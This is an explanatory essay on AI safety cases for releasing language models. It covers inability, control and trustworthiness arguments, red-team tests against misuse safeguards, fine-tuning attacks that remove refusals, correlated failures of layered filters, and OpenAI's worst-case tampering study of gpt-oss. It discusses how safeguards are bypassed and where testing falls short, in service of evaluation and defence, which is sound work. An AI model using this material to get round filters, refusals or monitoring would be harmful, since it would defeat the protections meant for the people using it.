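A company deciding whether to release a model has to argue from the model's robustness profile to a conclusion about harm. A safety case sets out that argument so that others can check it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI and reports that six industries in the UK already present safety evidence this way.

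### Claim, setting, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case might be that a chat service has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The setting specifies who can reach the model, what they can do to it and for how long. The argument splits the claim into smaller claims, each narrow enough for a test or an expert to support. The evidence is the test results and the experts' findings.

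Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe several kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even with every restriction removed. A control argument relies on measures around the model, such as filters and monitoring. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's own behaviour, including its refusals. A low ASR under prompt attacks is evidence of trustworthiness. A fine-tuning attack can support an inability argument, because it removes the refusals and shows what the model can do without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same division for misuse, arguing from inability while the model lacks the dangerous ability and from safeguards once it has it.

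Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full case for a hypothetical closed assistant that could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. The developer trains it to refuse, filters its inputs and outputs, bans suspicious accounts and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red team (people paid to find ways around the safeguards) then tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. If a novice makes $Q$ requests a day, and getting $r$ of them past the safeguards takes $E(r)$ extra days, then

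$$p_{\text{with}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{without}}(r/Q)$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of causing the harm after $t$ days of work, with or without safeguards. At 10 requests a day, 200 requests take 20 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up before then. An ASR can't show this, because it doesn't measure how much effort an attacker is willing to spend.

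The hypothetical company also promises to fix or withdraw the assistant within a month of learning that the risk is rising. A company that has published its weights can't make that promise. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone released a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards, so responding within a month was fast enough.

### Which surfaces matter in which setting

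| | Closed service | Service that offers fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any user | Any user | Anyone |
| Decoding | Repeated queries, and any settings the interface allows | Same as a closed service | Anyone, without limits |
| Fine-tuning | Staff, or someone who steals the weights | Customers, on data the company can screen | Anyone, without limits |
| Quantization | The company | The company | Anyone |
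| Activation steering | The company | The company | Anyone |
| Filters and bans | In force | In force | Users can switch filters off, and there are no accounts to ban |

The developer of a closed service mainly needs to test prompts and decoding with the filters on, using the same quantized copy it serves to customers. Offering fine-tuning changes the case a great deal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's own service compromised a closed model's safety training, costing less than $0.20. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied with most harmful requests after a fine-tuning attack.

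The safety case for such a service therefore has to cover the customers' versions as well as the original. The company can still screen the training data, add safety examples during training, and retest or repair each version before anyone uses it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning require the provider to control the process, so they can't protect downloadable weights.

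Amazon has released models in two of these settings. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* concluded that a closed model was safe for public release. On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo and told customers they could run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Amazon's download page has tags for 8-bit precision and MXFP4, one of the 4-bit formats that Kaya tested. An argument that was sound for Nova Premier would not apply to Ergo, even if the two models behaved identically, because it could depend on restrictions that Ergo's users don't face.

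Publishing weights rules out most control arguments, because they require the developer to keep the weights secure. Trustworthiness arguments are also weak against deliberate misuse, since every model in TamperBench gave harmful help after tampering. That leaves inability as the main safety argument for an open-weight model that someone might misuse.

One company's release of an open-weight model can also weaken another company's safety case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

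### Substituting one test for another

Fine-tuning tests may be useful even to a company that never lets outsiders fine-tune its model. Its safety case has to cover prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, and testing known attacks gives only a lower bound on the harm a prompt could cause. Fine-tuning might give an upper estimate. A prompt can only draw out abilities the model already has, so a version trained to use those abilities freely should be at least as harmful as the original under any prompt. Che and colleagues compare this approach to engineering, where buildings have to withstand several times their expected load.

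Their results partly support the idea, since fine-tuning matched or beat the best public prompt attack on 64 of 65 models and a private one on 60. Even if the models had been independent, five exceptions would put the true exception rate between about 3% and 17%. The pattern has also already failed once, when the multi-turn attack Cascade beat fine-tuning in the refusal experiment, and refusal is the behaviour most safety cases would rely on.

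The comparison with buildings also makes the reasoning look stronger than it is, because an engineer can measure the expected load and the test load in the same unit, while prompts and fine-tuning have no common unit. The reasoning can also fail in at least three ways. First, the fine-tuning may be too weak or may damage the model's abilities, so the test understates what the original model can do. Second, a prompt may supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a model trained to be ignorant of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Third, the developer may have trained the model specifically to resist fine-tuning, in which case a low score would reflect a defence that a prompt attack might not have to overcome.

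Even a trustworthy upper estimate of attack success helps only if it is low. If a fine-tuned model fulfils 90% of harmful requests, knowing that no prompt will succeed more often is useless. Fine-tuning is much more informative when the model no longer refuses but still can't do the dangerous task.

A developer could also use a correlation across models to predict the result of a test it hasn't run. Suppose that results from prompt attacks predict a fine-tuning ASR of 20% for a new model, and that such predictions are typically off by 10 points. A cautious safety case would then have to assume about 40%, which is two typical errors above the prediction. The developer would also need evidence that the new model resembles those used to fit the correlation, which is hard to provide for a model with a new kind of defence.

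### Layering safeguards

A closed service often has two safeguards against the same request, such as refusal training and a filter, and an attacker has to beat both. If each fails on 10% of attempts, both will fail on 1% (10% × 10%) only if their failures are independent.

To allow for a relationship, write each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The probability that both fail is the average of the product of the two numbers, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. A number that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

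$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + c\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $c$ is the correlation across attempts. For two safeguards with equal failure rates, this gives:

| Each safeguard fails | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |

With both failure rates at 10% and a correlation $c$ of 0.5, the filter misses 55% of the harmful requests that get past the refusal training, although it misses only 10% of harmful requests overall. The correlation matters more as the safeguards improve. At failure rates of 1%, a correlation of 0.5 makes a joint failure about fifty times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

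Failures can be correlated even if the safeguards work in unrelated ways, because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 20% of harmful requests are skilfully disguised, and each safeguard misses 46% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each safeguard then fails 10% of the time. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 4.2% of all requests, which makes $c$ about 0.36. An attacker who learns to disguise every request will beat both safeguards 21% of the time. A safety case should use the failure rate for the requests a determined attacker would make, which may be very different from the average over a test set.

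Building both safeguards from the same model probably makes them more likely to fail together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in a widely used open model can cause correlated failures in the applications built on it. The same could happen to a chat model and a filter derived from the same model.

The simplest way to avoid estimating $c$ is to attack the safeguards together. In the example from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the red team faces the refusals and filters at once, so the result already includes any correlation between them. Only account bans get a separate test. The company adds time to red-teamers' scores for each ban they would have received, instead of locking them out. If replacing an account takes ten hours, someone who takes 40 hours and would have been banned six times scores 100 hours. This keeps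 the connection between a jailbreak and how often it triggers a ban, which two entirely separate tests would lose.

To show with 95% confidence that both safeguards fail together less than 1% of the time, a company needs to test them together on about 300 independent, representative attempts and see no joint failures.

### Correlation across models is not correlation across attempts

Correlation across models helps with substitution, because it lets a tester predict one failure rate from another. Correlation across attempts undermines layering, because the second safeguard tends to fail when it is needed. Six invented services show why neither correlation can be worked out from the other:

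| Service | Refusal fails | Filter fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| E | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| F | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Across services A, B and C, the two failure rates have a correlation of 1, so a tester could predict one exactly from the other. But within each service the failures are independent, so the chance that both safeguards fail is the product of their failure rates. Across D, E and F, the correlation is −1. But within each of these services, the safeguard that fails less often fails only when the other does too, so $c$ is between 0.67 and 1 and adding the other safeguard prevents no further failures.

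It would therefore be a mistake to use the high correlations that Che and colleagues found between prompt attacks as $c$, because those are correlations across models. Estimating $c$ requires a record of which safeguards failed on each attempt, and a table of attack success rates doesn't contain one.

### How OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss

The clearest real safety argument based on a tampering test comes from OpenAI, which published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

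Further training that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without reducing the model's general ability. The researchers then trained it for biology with web browsing, and for cybersecurity in simulated hacking challenges. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts. Testing only the released model would have measured its refusals rather than its ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

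OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the argument as two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach what the company calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Its safety advisory group concluded that they couldn't. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

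The answer to the first question is a fairly good inability argument, because OpenAI tested the most important attack surface with a stronger attack than most outsiders could mount. The retrained model beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, on only one of four internal biology tests, and by a single point. However, the study focused on fine-tuning and used a near-final version of the model rather than the released one.

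The comparison with other open models is weaker support, because small increases in capability add up. If ten developers each release a model 3 points more capable than the last, the frontier moves 30 points, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. The researchers also didn't retrain the other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. That error is on the cautious side, since it makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was.

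Inability will also become harder to show. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products as High in biology when it released gpt-oss, and Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model is now only about three months behind the closed ones. Removing dangerous material before training might help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained this way was more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biology through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. But Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect from roughly halving several biology datasets, so a partial reduction may not be enough.

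### A short case for an open-weight model

Suppose a company wants to publish a chat model's weights. It claims that, for the next two years, no modified version will give a novice enough help to carry out a biological attack, and ordinary copies will still refuse harmful requests.

| Step | What the company has to show | Does it need its own test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attackers can use all five surfaces, without filters | No: it follows from publishing the weights |
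| 2 | The test tasks cover what a novice would need | No, but outside experts should review them |
| 3 | The model still fails the tasks after malicious fine-tuning | Yes, with many settings and no large loss of ability |
| 4 | Documents and web search don't make up the difference | Yes, on the fine-tuned versions |
| 5 | Steering, pruning or merging with other models doesn't recover more | Yes, on the original and the fine-tuned versions |
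| 6 | Rounding the weights doesn't make the fine-tuned versions more capable | A quick check, since rounding is unlikely to add ability |
| 7 | Common 4-bit copies and harmlessly fine-tuned versions still refuse | Yes, on the actual files, since 4-bit copies can differ |
| 8 | Better methods won't close the remaining gap within two years | Nobody can test this yet, so the case needs a margin |

Developers most often publish the original model's ASR under prompt attacks. This figure is only a baseline for step 7 and doesn't establish any of these steps.

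Suppose experts decide that a score of 70% on the tasks would be dangerous. The original model refuses and scores zero. The most capable modified version scores 54% on 300 questions, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 60%. If the experts allow 10 points for better methods, the upper end reaches 70% and the company can't support its claim. With the same score on 1,200 questions, the interval would be about 51% to 57%, and the upper end plus the allowance would be 67%, just below the threshold. But if documents raised the score to 62%, the score plus the allowance would be 72%, and the company couldn't support its claim however many questions it used.

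The result depends heavily on the 10 points, which are a guess. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set their warning levels more conservatively, because they can't rely on restricted access to limit the harm from a mistake. The two-year limit is also somewhat artificial. When the safety case for a closed service expires, its developer can apply for an extension or shut the service down, but people will keep using downloaded weights whether or not anyone renews the safety case.

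### When testing everything costs too much

A developer could object that this is already a lot of testing, and that testing every combination would be impossible. Three fine-tuning datasets with 40 settings each, four precisions, three kinds of steering, five prompt attacks and three decoding settings make 21,600 combinations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls exhaustive testing of tampering attacks "computationally prohibitive", and adds that researchers don't yet know which tests are redundant. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

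The objection is right that some extrapolation is unavoidable. No other industry tests every combination of conditions, and a rule that required it would prohibit releases. But the expense of testing 21,600 combinations does not justify skipping tests of single surfaces. Running the same requests on a popular 4-bit copy or with a forced opening costs very little compared with training the model.

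A company could test a random sample of the combinations. If 60 of them all stay below the danger level, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the full set exceed it. That is fairly reassuring about accidents, because people who modify a model for ordinary reasons aren't looking for the worst combination. Attackers do look for it, and 5% of 21,600 combinations would still be more than a thousand. To guard against attackers, the company would do better to start from the most damaging single change and search for additions that make it worse.

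Whatever the company leaves untested should appear in the safety case as an assumption. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing the opposite side, and those experts could use their own budget to test the combinations the company skipped. A staged release would give them time to do this. If the company first lets a limited group use and fine-tune the model on the company's own servers, it can still change its mind about the release when an assumption turns out to be wrong.
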